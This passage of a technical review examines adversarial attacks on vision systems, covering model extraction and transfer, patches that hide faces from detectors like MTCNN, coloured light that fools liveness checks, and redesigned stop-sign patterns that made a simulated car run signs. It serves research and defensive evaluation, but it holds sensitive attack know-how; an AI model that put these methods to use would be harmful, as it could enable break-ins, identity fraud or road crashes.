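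When an attacker switches to a robust surrogate, an ordinary private model loses about six more points of accuracy and a robust private model loses about 35 more, so publishing robust models mainly weakens other robust models. The effect may be this large partly because the researchers trained the robust models against changes of 2/255 but attacked them with changes of 16/255. The models also classified only 50% to 72% of unaltered pictures correctly, and none was a detector.

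### What an attacker needs to know

Tong, Chen and colleagues measured the value of different kinds of knowledge in *FACESEC*, a 2021 study of five face recognition systems. The attacker wanted to avoid recognition and knew the system's architecture, its training data, both or neither. With both, the attacker could rebuild the system and attack it directly. These are some of the success rates:

| System and attack | Neither | Training data | Architecture | Both |
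|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, stickers | 1% | 1% | 92% | 100% |
| FaceNet, glasses frame | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| VGGFace, glasses frame | 23% | 28% | 70% | 99% |
| ArcFace101, glasses frame | 3% | 3% | 26% | 98% |
| ArcFace50, faint change to whole picture | 87% | 90% | 81% | 99% |

Knowing the architecture helped attackers far more than knowing the training data in nearly every case. The last row is an exception, where the attack hardly needed either. Secrecy protected much better against accessories, which confine the attack to a small area, than against faint changes to the whole picture.

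Knowing the architecture may help an attacker partly because it also identifies the weights the target started from. Tong and colleagues built each target by adding a layer to a public face model and training it further. They probably built the surrogates the same way. If so, a surrogate with the right architecture also started from the target's public weights, and the attack may have succeeded because of that shared starting point. Either way, an integrator who names the public model in a product's documentation helps attackers more than one who describes the training pictures.

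These systems chose among 100 people they had been trained on. Most face products instead compare embeddings of people who were not in the training data. When Tong and colleagues tested two public models this way, the glasses fooled VGGFace 79% of the time and FaceNet 54%, even though the attacker knew neither the architecture nor the training data. The researchers added the glasses digitally, and real glasses might fool the models less often.

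### Other routes to a private model

An attacker who can use the product doesn't have to rely on transfer alone. If the product returns a score, they can estimate the gradient by changing the picture slightly and seeing how the score changes. Testing one color value at a time would take 150,528 queries per step for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so practical methods change many values at once. If the product returns only a label, the attacker picks a direction in which to change the picture, measures how far the picture has to move before the label changes, and then looks for a direction with a shorter distance.

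Public models also help with this search. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses them to find promising directions. This improved attacks on CLIP, even though the public models were trained on ImageNet labels and CLIP was trained on captions. Using more public models improved the attacks further.

An attacker can also use the product's answers as labels to train a surrogate, or copy, of its model. At an assumed price of $1.50 per thousand pictures, a cloud service would label 100,000 pictures for $150. A cloud service can limit or flag unusual queries, but somebody who buys a camera or a door lock can query it at home for months.

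The most direct way to get a product's model is to extract the file. Yujin Huang and colleagues did this with hundreds of Android apps. Encryption makes it harder, but a phone has to decrypt the model before running it, so someone who controls the phone can look for it in memory. Extracting a model from a car takes more skill and access to the vehicle's computer, and the manufacturer can replace the model with an update. Until it does, one successful extraction exposes every car that runs the same version. Comma.ai publishes openpilot's driving model, so nobody needs to extract it.

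### The argument over withholding weights

Keeping models secret protects only future ones, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The best argument for keeping future models secret is that attackers can't practice on them, so a burglar's first reliable test of an adversarial patch is in front of the camera.

Suppose the burglar has a 20% chance of being caught on each failed attempt and keeps trying until one succeeds. If the patch works 90% of the time, the chance of being caught before succeeding is about 2%. If it works 30% of the time, the chance is about 32%. Failed attempts matter much less to someone who uploads pictures to a website and risks only a blocked account. They may matter a lot on the road, where one set of tests on commercial cars found a transfer rate of only 6.67%.

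The case for openness is that defenders need the weights too. With them, anyone can compute a strong attack on the model itself. An attack transferred from a surrogate model may fail only because the tester chose a poor surrogate. Awad and colleagues note that some early defences hid a model's gradients and seemed to work until attackers adapted. An integrator who buys a closed model may not be able to check whether its supplier relies on such a defence. Open weights also let outsiders fix a weakness with further training and share the result.

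Under Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This is a good reason not to depend on a secret model, because a key is short and easy to replace, while every product contains the whole model and replacing it means training another. But the principle doesn't show that publishing a model is harmless.

Openness helps defenders only if fixes reach the products. Developers still download old releases in large numbers, and a camera installed years ago may never get an update, in which case attackers can exploit a published weakness for as long as the camera stays in use.

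If the publisher of a general model withholds its weights, the public loses most of its ability to test the model. Much less is lost when an integrator withholds a version it has fine-tuned, provided that independent testers can examine that version under contract. It seems sensible for integrators to keep the finished model private but to test it as though the attacker had a copy.

Measurements on deployed products could help resolve this disagreement. Testers could attack the same product with printed patterns made at three levels of knowledge: the product's name only, the public model it started from, and its exact weights. They would record whether each attack made the whole product act wrongly. The difference between the first two success rates would show how much hiding the starting model protects the product, and the difference between the last two how much hiding the fine-tuned weights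 does. With 100 independent trials at each level, a success rate near 40% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

The testers should also record how long it took to identify or extract the model, how many attempts they made on the product, and whether the operator noticed. Publishers, in turn, would have to report how many externally discovered weaknesses they had repaired, and integrators would have to report what share of their installed products had received the repairs.

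## What happens to a face system when its face detector is fooled?

A face system can recognise, blur or count only the faces that its detector finds. When the detector misses a face, the encoder never receives a crop of it. Alignment fails too, because software can't locate landmarks on a face it hasn't found, as *Fast Facial Landmark Detection and Applications* (2021) points out. An attacker who fools the detector therefore doesn't need to fool the encoder, however robust it is.

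What the attacker gains depends on the product:

| Product | If the detector misses a face | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Door lock | The door stays shut | Only someone who wants to keep people out |
| Camera that compares passers-by with a watchlist | The system makes no comparison and raises no alert | A person on the list |
| Tool that blurs faces before publication | The face stays visible | Anyone who wants to identify the person |

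Hiding from the face detector would help a banned customer walk past a watchlist camera, but not an intruder at a face-operated lock, who needs the lock to detect his face and match it to somebody else's. If the system blurs faces, a pattern that hides a face from the detector could harm its wearer. Someone who wears one at a demonstration to avoid face recognition might be the only person whose face a broadcaster's software leaves unblurred.

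### Where an attack enters MTCNN

MTCNN runs three small networks in sequence:

1. P-Net scans the picture with a small window, scores each position for how likely it is to show a face, and proposes boxes.
2. R-Net rescores the proposed boxes, discards many of them and adjusts the rest.
3. O-Net makes the final decision and marks five landmarks on each face.

P-Net's window is 12 by 12 pixels, so the program repeatedly shrinks the picture to find larger faces. With a common setting, each copy is 0.709 times as wide as the last, which halves its area. In a copy one tenth as wide as the original, the window covers an area 120 pixels wide in the original, and in the next copy about 169. A face 140 pixels wide should therefore score best in those two copies. As the person approaches the camera, the face grows and P-Net detects it in smaller copies, so a printed pattern has to work at several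 sizes.

Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*, knew of no earlier published attack on MTCNN. They thought this was probably because its design makes it hard to run gradient attacks through all three networks at once. They considered attacking P-Net's boxes, O-Net's output or the whole sequence, but chose the face scores from P-Net, the first network, as the easiest target. Lowering those scores is enough to hide a face, because R-Net and O-Net never process a region that P-Net has rejected.

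Their program lowered the face scores in only three neighbouring copies of the picture, because using every copy would have taken too much computing. It averaged over photographs with different head positions, sizes and brightness, a method Athalye and colleagues introduced. It also simulated how a flat print bends around a face, and favoured smooth patterns. For the medical-mask version, it penalised black areas to make the mask look less unusual.

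Kaziakhmedov and colleagues printed the patterns on an ordinary black-and-white printer and attached them to a medical mask or to both cheeks. They then filmed the wearers close up, at mid-range and from far away, and measured how often MTCNN missed the face. They reported that the attack worked in front of a real camera, but less well on people whose pictures they hadn't used to make the pattern. This limitation is little help against a criminal who can make a pattern from photos of himself, but it would stop him from selling one design to everybody. A plain medical mask already covers half the face, so a fair test has to compare a patterned mask with a plain one.

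### One generator or one patch for every face

A year earlier, Bose and Aarabi had attacked a face detector built on Faster R-CNN (*Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization*, 2018). They trained a generator to produce a faint change for any face picture, as Lei and colleagues later did against encoders. The generator's loss combined the size of the change with a penalty for every proposed box that the detector still scored as a face. The generator needs the detector's weights only during training, so somebody who received a trained one could use it without the detector. Once trained, it altered 1,000 pictures in 1.21 seconds on one graphics card.

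In 600 cropped photographs, the detector found 597 faces before the attack and 3 after. Lowering the detector's threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 recovered only five more. Saving the altered pictures as JPEG files at a typical quality raised the share of detected faces from 0.5% to 5%, while very heavy compression restored most of the detections. The attack works only on image files, so it can't hide somebody who walks past a camera.

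Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, looked for a single visible patch that hides any face. They pasted it digitally over the upper part of each face, at half the face's width and height, and tested a detector on WIDER FACE, a large public collection of everyday photographs. The table gives results for the collection's easiest faces:

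| What covers part of the face | Real faces found | Share of detections that were real faces |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.4% | 99.0% |
| Random noise | 54.9% | 99.1% |
| A photograph of another face (three tried) | 30.2% to 39.5% | 51.8% to 98.4% |
| An optimised patch that started as noise | 2.7% | 2.7% |

A patch of random noise hid about a quarter of the faces that the detector would otherwise have found, because it covered part of each face. The optimised patch hid nearly all of them. Yang and colleagues correctly write that an ordinary face photograph can't replace the optimised patch, but their claim that the photograph doesn't fool the detector seems too strong, since in their own results it roughly halved the number of faces found.

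The detector missed more than a quarter of the easy faces even without a patch, because the researchers counted only detections scoring above 0.99. A product with a lower threshold would find more faces, with or without the patch, so these figures don't predict how well the patch would work there.

The last column is low because the optimised patches came to look like faces, both to people and to the detector. This happened even when the researchers started from a picture of a lemon or a parachute. Their loss helps to explain it. The program maximised

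−(1/N) Σ log Sᵢ,

where Sᵢ is the face score of a candidate box and N the number of boxes included. It included only boxes whose overlap with the real face was above 0.6, where overlap means the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A patch half as wide and half as high as the face has an overlap of 0.25 with it. The loss therefore pushed down detections of the real face but did nothing to prevent a detection of the patch.

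A false face on the forehead matters little to somebody avoiding a watchlist, because the system would crop the patch, compute an embedding and probably match it to nobody. It could be a problem if a guard sees the boxes on a screen. Yang and colleagues therefore also made patches that lower the score of every high-scoring box, including those on the patch itself. These patches hid faces without adding false ones. They report that patches made for one detector also fooled others.

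All three studies predate newer choices such as YuNet, so their success rates belong only to the detectors that the researchers tested.

### Fooling the detector and the encoder together

To impersonate someone, an attacker has to fool the encoder while still letting the detector find a face. Large glasses give the attacker more room for a pattern, but they also cover features that the detector relies on. If the detector misses the face, the pattern never reaches the encoder.

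Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023), in *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, handled this by adding two losses together:

total = α × detection loss + matching loss,

where α sets how much the detector counts. Depending on the aim, the detection loss raises or lowers P-Net's face scores. The matching loss moves the embedding towards the person the attacker wants to imitate, or away from the attacker's own stored embedding.

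They tried three combinations on a system with MTCNN and a separate encoder. The table gives P-Net's average face score over the five people in the test, and the share of attacks that achieved both aims:

| Aim | No glasses | Glasses with random pattern | Glasses with optimised pattern | Both aims achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be detected and match someone else | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 93% |
| Be detected but match nobody | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 100% |
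| Avoid both detection and a match | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 100% |

In the first two rows, the large frames alone made the faces undetectable, and the optimised pattern made them detectable again. The thin frames in the last row hid little of the face until the researchers optimised the pattern. Attacks aimed at only one component always fooled that component but succeeded against the whole system less than half the time.

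The second aim makes sense where a system has what Singh and colleagues call a "no face alarm", which sounds when the system detects no usable face. They write that these alarms are common in security systems that require people to face the camera, but mostly absent from surveillance systems. If an integrator adds one, an evader has to fool the encoder instead of the detector, and this study suggests that an attacker with both sets of weights can do that.

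The test was very small, with five pictures of each person, and used digitally added glasses. It shows that the two aims are compatible, but its 100% success rate is weak evidence of how well printed glasses would work in front of a door. The backdoored detectors described earlier, which misplace a face's landmarks, offer another way to attack both steps.

### Attacks made for a different pipeline

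An attacker may know a product's encoder but guess its detector wrongly. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, measured how much a wrong guess matters. They altered 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities so that the ArcFace encoder would no longer match them to the right person. The attacker had ArcFace's exact weights, and only the image preprocessing differed from the target system's.

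The researchers used seven detectors, including newer ones such as RetinaFace and a YOLOv8 face detector. They did not try to make the detectors fail. Each one crops a face a little differently, so a change that the attacker optimised for one crop may work less well in another. These are some of the success rates for LowKey, an attack originally designed to protect photographs on social media:

| Detector used to make the attack | MTCNN in product | OpenCV in product | Dlib in product | YOLOv8 in product | RetinaFace in product |
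|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| RetinaFace | 100% | 64% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| CenterFace | 58% | 22% | 80% | 51% | 53% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 97% | 90% | 92% |

In the worst case for the attacker, a different detector cut the success rate from 100% to 22%. But MTCNN, YOLOv8 and RetinaFace crop faces similarly, so switching from one of these to another gives almost no protection. Attacks made with OpenCV's detector succeed at least 90% of the time against every other detector in the table.

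Some of the differences come from the match threshold, which the researchers set separately for each detector. After the attack made with MTCNN, the altered pictures were more similar to the originals with Dlib's crops (0.56 on a scale from −1 to 1) than with OpenCV's (0.39), so Dlib's crops had undone more of the attack. Yet the attack succeeded 96% of the time with Dlib and only 66% with OpenCV. The thresholds also let 5% of comparisons between different people count as matches, which is lenient for a lock. Under a stricter threshold, altered pictures would be less likely to match, so the accidental protection would be smaller.

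Croft and colleagues compared four common ways of calculating the pixels of a smaller picture, and the success rates stayed the same. This is consistent with the earlier results for AFOG, where returning pictures to their original size restored most of a detector's accuracy, because that step changed the picture's final size and not just how its pixels were calculated.

Changing the pixels also moved the detector's box slightly, which weakened the attacks even when the attacker had used the right detector. With MTCNN, the box on the altered picture had an overlap of 0.94 with the original box, and LowKey's similarity score rose from −0.58 to −0.30 (a higher score means a weaker attack). The success rates in the table exclude this effect because the researchers kept the original crops. The rates would probably be lower in a working product.

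An attacker can plan for this by averaging over several detectors and resizing methods while making the attack. When Croft and colleagues did so, LowKey's success rate against OpenCV's detector rose from 66% to 90%, and another attack's rose from 69% to 89%. They drew their detectors from the same public library as the ones they tested, which slightly inflates the results. But a real attacker can download the same library, and an integrator who relies on an unusual crop for protection would have to keep the detector secret.

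### Checks that a live person is present

A presentation attack is an attempt to mislead a face system by showing something to its camera, such as a printed photograph, a phone screen or a mask. Presentation-attack detection is the formal name for liveness detection and related checks. Its standard tests use two error rates, the share of attacks that the check accepts and the share of genuine people it rejects.

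The international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, mainly covers how to measure and report errors, so a good result applies only to the attacks the tester chose. A tester could include printed adversarial glasses, but would first have to optimise a pattern for the product. NIST, the American standards agency, runs a large evaluation programme, FATE, which includes presentation attacks. According to *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025), FATE doesn't explicitly address adversarial examples.

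Even a perfect liveness check could let some optimised patterns through. A person wearing adversarial glasses is still a live person in front of a real camera, so a check that tests for this should accept them. If a pattern hides the face from the detector, the liveness check may have no crop to examine. The tax fraudsters described earlier did not need a printed object, because they replaced the camera feed.

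The InsightFace case study by Sadman and colleagues shows how easily people confuse liveness with identity. Besides swapped and blended faces, they tested three "presentation" pictures. They made these by removing the colour, blurring the picture, inverting it and raising the contrast to imitate a print, rather than by photographing a real one. InsightFace accepted two of the three as the same person, with scores of 0.34 and 0.30, and rejected the third at 0.07. The two accepted pictures did show the same person, so the encoder was arguably right, although the researchers counted both matches as failures. The system lacked a separate check for photographs.

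Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, attacked a liveness check. Their method, AdvColor, shines coloured light on a printed photograph of the victim so that the liveness model classifies the print as a live face. The encoder can easily match the print to the victim, because it is a photograph of them. A search program finds suitable colours using only the liveness model's "live" or "spoof" outputs, without access to its weights. The search averages over changes in brightness, angle and position, and favours pictures that would also pass an image-quality check.

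In ordinary light, 7% of the printed photographs fooled the public liveness model that the researchers attacked. With coloured light in the best arrangement, 96% fooled it, and 88% passed the whole sequence of liveness, quality and identity checks. The light and tripod cost less than $38. When the researchers used one fixed colour on many different photographs, 87% passed the whole sequence with the camera facing the print directly, but only 42% passed with the camera at an angle. The researchers took the pictures with a phone and passed them to their own pipeline, so they didn't test the attack against a lock's camera or its instructions to the user.

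The researchers also photographed prints under randomly chosen colours and submitted 500 pictures to two commercial liveness models, which accepted 10.6% and 3.2%. The rates were low partly because the commercial systems required the area around the face to be visible, and the edge of the paper there reveals the print. One model also rejected many pictures because of the unusual light. However, the researchers had not optimised the colours for either model, so an attacker with more access might do better.

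Even a 3.2% success rate could matter if a product allows unlimited attempts. If attempts were independent, twenty would give about a 48% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.968²⁰), compared with 9% for three. Repeated attempts with the same print probably aren't independent, so the true chance may be lower.

Cao and colleagues then asked 40 people who said they worked in industry which attacks worried them. Of these, 78% thought conspicuous attacks such as stickers and coloured light more harmful than faint pixel changes, and 98% thought them easier to carry out. Half said customers had already reported conspicuous attacks. The researchers recruited participants anonymously through an online job platform and included AdvColor among the examples they showed, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The answers are consistent with the sceptics' argument that real attackers choose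 easy methods.

### Software that looks for altered pictures

Some developers add a separate model that rejects adversarial pictures before they reach the encoder. Tremoço and colleagues tested this idea in a competition they organised for the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics, using good-quality portraits like those in visa applications. The organisers made all the attacks digitally and aimed them at recognition, not the face detector. For attacks that had to be optimised against a surrogate model, they used a public ArcFace model from InsightFace.

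| Submission | Attacks missed | Clean pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BioLab, first entry | 0.19% | 3.47% |
| BioLab, second entry | 0.16% | 16.98% |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% |

BioLab's first entry won. At an entrance where 10,000 genuine people pass each week, it would wrongly stop about 347 of them, compared with 43 for Team-Roma's. That might be acceptable at an airport that already has staff beside the gates, but probably not at an unattended office unless there was another way in. A low rate of false alarms means little without the rate of missed attacks, since the last entry raised no false alarms only because it flagged nothing.

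A second part of the competition tested how robust recognition itself was. Against the winning system, Team-Roma's, evasion attempts succeeded 14% of the time with one gradient method and 41% with another. A plain grid of black lines over the face succeeded 71% of the time and crude damage to the pixel values 82%, though neither needs any optimisation. A guard would notice the grid, but it might go undetected on a website that processes uploads automatically.

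### Evasion as protection

Many of the attacks in this field began as privacy tools. LowKey and TIP-IM, another attack that Croft and colleagues tested, let people alter their photographs before posting them, so that a company collecting pictures from the web can't match theirs to a name. In public places, a printed pattern can serve the same purpose. A woman hiding from a violent former partner or a protester who fears reprisals may want one to avoid being recognised by a shop's cameras, but so would a shoplifter on the shop's watchlist.

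Evasion seems to be easier than impersonation. Against Team-Roma's system, the two gradient methods succeeded in 14% and 41% of evasion attempts, but in only 6% and 20% of attempts to match a chosen person. Tremoço and colleagues write that this held across all teams, but their results contain one exception, SaeidUCC's system. That system performed so badly on unaltered pictures that the exception probably doesn't mean much.

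Protecting privacy is more demanding than helping a burglar evade a camera. The burglar can prepare for one camera and needs to succeed only once. Someone who posts altered photographs has to evade every system that might process them for as long as they stay online, and can't improve a copy that someone else has already made. If each of ten photographs independently has a 98% chance of escaping a match, the chance that at least one is matched is about 18%. At the 66% success rate that LowKey had with an unexpected detector, that chance is about 98%.

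Another drawback of printed patterns is that they attract human attention. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues' patterns would suit a person who prepares one for their own face, but a scarf or plain medical mask is easier to get and harder to object to. How much an optimised pattern adds to a plain covering therefore matters as much for privacy as for crime.

Making face detectors harder to fool would help face-blurring tools and face locks, but it would also take away one way to avoid unwanted surveillance. Whether that is a loss depends on who runs the camera and what rules they follow. Researchers can't settle that question by choosing which patterns to publish, because the same pattern helps both a stalker's victim and a thief.

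### What tests on commercial systems would settle

Researchers have tried physical attacks on commercial face systems. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 papers from 2016 to 2024. In laboratory studies, researchers typically photograph somebody wearing an adversarial pattern and submit the picture to an open model or to an online service such as Face++, Microsoft's Azure or Baidu. This doesn't test the product's own camera and may not test its liveness check. Other researchers have tested complete products, including the face unlock on an iPhone 11 and a Samsung Galaxy S10. The survey still lists transferring attacks to confidential commercial systems as an unsolved problem for attackers.

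A more informative test would put people in front of the finished product, with its own camera and all its checks switched on. Some would wear an optimised pattern, and others a plain object of the same shape and size. The test would include people whose pictures weren't used to make the pattern, and would record which step stopped each attempt: detection, liveness, image quality or matching. For watchlist cameras, people would have to walk past at normal speed, because a pattern that hides a face in most frames still fails if the system gets one good crop of the face.

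Such a test would show whether patterns made on public detectors hide faces from commercial ones, and how much of the effect comes from merely covering the face. It would also show whether liveness checks reject live people who wear these patterns. If none of 300 independent attempts succeeded, the testers could be about 95% confident that the true success rate was below 1%. They would need to repeat the test whenever the detector changed, since Croft and colleagues found that the same attack on the same encoder can succeed almost always or only one time in five, depending on the detector.

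## Does a fooled detector make a vehicle drive wrongly?

A car approaching a stop sign films it for several seconds, and its detector can miss the sign in many of those frames as long as it finds the sign early enough for the car to stop. An attack that hides the sign in half the frames may therefore look strong in detector results without changing how the car drives.

### Stop signs in a simulator

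*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* tested this with three published ways of hiding a stop sign from detectors: RP₂ (Eykholt and colleagues), SIB (Zhao and colleagues) and FTE (2022). The researchers, mostly at the University of California, Irvine, tried five combinations of these attacks with four public detectors. None of the original teams had released its code, so the researchers rebuilt two of the attacks and, for SIB, printed sign images that Zhao and colleagues had shared.

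They put the signs beside a road and filmed them with a phone at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres, roughly as a passing car would see them. For each stretch of road, they calculated how often each detector found the sign. A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign while their program randomly deleted detections to match those rates. The car had a tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and the type of speed controller that openpilot uses.

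The detectors missed the altered signs in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, depending on the combination. But none of the five attacks made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, in ten runs per setting.

The reason is the tracker, which starts a track once the detector has found an object in a few consecutive frames and deletes it only after the detector has missed the object for a set number of consecutive frames. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres from the SIB sign, YOLOv3 still found it in 90.4% of frames, so the car was already tracking the sign when it had to start braking.

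The detector results were also weaker than they look. Detectors miss ordinary signs too when they are far away, and the paper gives those rates for the same nine stretches of road. Averaging them allows a fairer comparison:

| Attack and detector | Altered sign missed | Ordinary sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 66.4% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 44.5% |
| SIB, YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 44.5% |
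| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

RP₂, the attack with the highest score, raised YOLOv2's miss rate only about five points above its rate for an ordinary stop sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. Most of the attack's apparent success came from distances at which YOLOv2 would have missed any stop sign.

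### Aiming at the braking decision

The researchers then asked whether an attacker who understood the whole car could do better. They changed two things about how the attacks were optimised but kept the original teams' losses.

The first change concerns the size of the sign in the picture. A sign of real width L at distance D appears

s = f · L / D

pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. Earlier attackers had averaged over a range of sizes as though each were equally common. But a distant sign grows slowly and a near one quickly, so a car driving at constant speed takes many more frames of a small sign. The number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s².

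For example, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres wide appears 25 pixels wide at 30 metres, 50 at 15 metres and 75 at 10 metres. The car covers 15 metres while the sign grows from 25 to 50 pixels, but only 5 metres while it grows from 50 to 75. The camera therefore takes three times as many frames in the first interval, so the attacker should give sizes from 25 to 50 pixels more weight.

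The second change limits the attack to distances at which hiding the sign can affect whether the car stops. Once the car is closer than its braking distance, hiding the sign has no effect, because the car has already started to brake or can no longer stop in time. At long distances, the detector normally doesn't find the sign even without an attack. Optimising one pattern for the range in between is easier than making it work at every distance.

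With both changes, the car ran the sign in many more of the simulated runs:

| Attack and detector | Speed (mph) | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLOv2 | 25 | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 | 0% | 100% |

With both changes, violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Correcting the sizes alone raised them by 20 points, and limiting the distances alone by 28. The table covers only speeds at which, according to the paper, the car always stopped for an ordinary sign. The weakest result, 10%, also needed an extra penalty that made the pattern smoother. At 25 miles per hour, the car can brake late, when the sign appears large and is hard to hide.

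The original attacks therefore failed largely because they targeted the detector's average score. A better-informed attacker could make the same simulated car run the sign, but would need the detector's weights and a fair idea of how the car tracks objects and brakes.

Even the original attacks sometimes succeeded. When the researchers replaced hard braking (6.0 metres per second squared) with gentle braking (3.4), the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 succeeded in up to half the runs at 35 miles per hour, depending on the tracker's settings. A car braking gently from that speed needs about 36 metres to stop instead of 20, and YOLOv5 hardly ever detected the altered sign at 36 metres. An older pattern, printed on a T-shirt to hide pedestrians, was more effective. Averaged over three detectors and three speeds, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82%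 with a redesigned one.

Ten runs per setting is also a small sample. If the true violation rate were 20%, ten runs would still show no violations about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The tracking explanation makes the zero results more believable than the run count alone would.

### What four commercial cars displayed

Researchers had usually tested earlier sign attacks on real cars one model at a time. In 2019, Morgulis and colleagues reported in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* that printed signs designed using other classifiers fooled a car's production sign reader as the car drove past. The FTE team also reported success against one car, which it did not name.

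Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran a broader test on four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they list five possible models, one each from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, without saying which four they tested or which result belongs to which car.

The researchers used RP₂, SIB and FTE to make patterns that hide signs from two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then stuck the patterns on stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour speed limit signs. These were transfer attacks, because the weights of the cars' own models were not available. The researchers drove each car past the signs on an empty rooftop car park at 5 miles per hour, three times for each of 30 combinations. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver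 needed it.

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, but no attack disrupted that car's reading of speed limit signs. One of the two used RP₂, which had an original transfer rate of only 18.9%. FTE had the highest original rate, 89.8%, but fooled none of the four cars.

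An integrator can't infer much from any one of these failures. An attack that works half the time would still fail three attempts in a row with a probability of one in eight. But 84 failures in 90 attempts across four cars are good evidence that these particular patterns don't transfer reliably.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems high, because they tested one model from each of four brands but counted every car sold by five brands.

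They also measured only what the display showed. A driver who sees the stop sign may stop regardless of the display, while a car that brakes for signs automatically might use the detector's output differently. The detector also gets far more frames of the sign at 5 miles per hour than it would at normal speed. This makes the sign harder to hide, so the two successes are more striking and the failures a little less reassuring.

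### Cars that keep a sign in memory

Wang and colleagues then investigated why so many attacks failed. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed it and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. When they drove past the empty spot, three of the four cars still behaved as though the sign were there. These cars had stored the sign's type and position, and cleared them only after passing the spot. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds.

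This design makes sense even without an attacker, because a lorry may block the view of a sign and a new speed limit applies only once the car has passed it. It is also harder to defeat with a hiding attack than the majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2017. One period of successful detection, as short as a second, puts the sign in memory, and no number of later misses removes it.

The effect on a false sign is the opposite. If an attacker makes one appear for a moment, the system may store it and keep it until the car has driven past.

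Wang and colleagues turned this into two measures of success. Let d be the distance over which the detector normally sees the sign, v the car's speed and t the shortest time it takes to store a sign. On the approach, the car then has

m = d / (v · t)

chances to store the sign. With d = 30 metres, a speed of 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second) and t = 0.25 seconds, m is about nine. The researchers divide the approach into n equal stretches and measure the attack's success rate in each, fᵢ for hiding and aᵢ for appearing. The chance of success against the whole system is then

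hiding: f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

appearing: 1 − (1 − a₁)^(m/n) × (1 − a₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − aₙ)^(m/n)

A hiding attack has to succeed at every chance, so its overall success rate is the product of its success rates at each chance. An appearing attack has to succeed only once, so the probability that it fails overall is the product of its failure rates.

Ten independent chances with the same success rate at each show how far apart the two can be:

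| Success at each chance | Hiding works | Appearing works |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | almost always |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | almost never | 65% |

An attack that almost never hides a real sign and one that almost always creates a false one would both score "50% success" in a detector test.

Real frames are not independent, however, because neighbouring ones are so similar. Hiding a sign therefore succeeds more often than the multiplication suggests, and making one appear succeeds less often. If all ten chances succeeded or failed together, a 90% attack would hide the sign 90% of the time. The true figure probably lies between 35% and 90%, and only a drive-by test can measure it.

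The new measures sharply lower the scores of older hiding attacks. Even when the attacker has the detector's weights, RP₂ falls from 56.8% to 6.6% and FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%, while SIB does better, falling from 87.1% to 45.1%. FTE is weakest from 15 to 20 metres, where it hides the sign in only 3.1% of frames. Against six detectors that the attacker had not used, the average for the three attacks drops from 39.1% to 12.6%.

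Oddly, RP₂ and FTE score higher in that transfer test (14.5% and 11.0%) than against the detectors they were made for, possibly because some of the six detectors miss distant signs without any attack and the measure counts those misses as successes. If so, the measure has the same flaw as the detector scores in the simulator study.

The new measure has the opposite effect on appearing attacks. The SIB method can also produce false stop signs, which score 87.6% when the attacker has the detector's weights and 64.2% in transfer, well above the hiding version. Under the older measure, hiding had seemed about three times as effective as producing false signs when the attacker had the weights.

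Zhao and colleagues also designed a nested pattern, with one part for long range and another for short range, to make false signs work at more distances. It raised the average success rate per frame by 22 percentage points, but the chance of planting a sign in memory rose only from 98.2% with a simple false sign to 100%.

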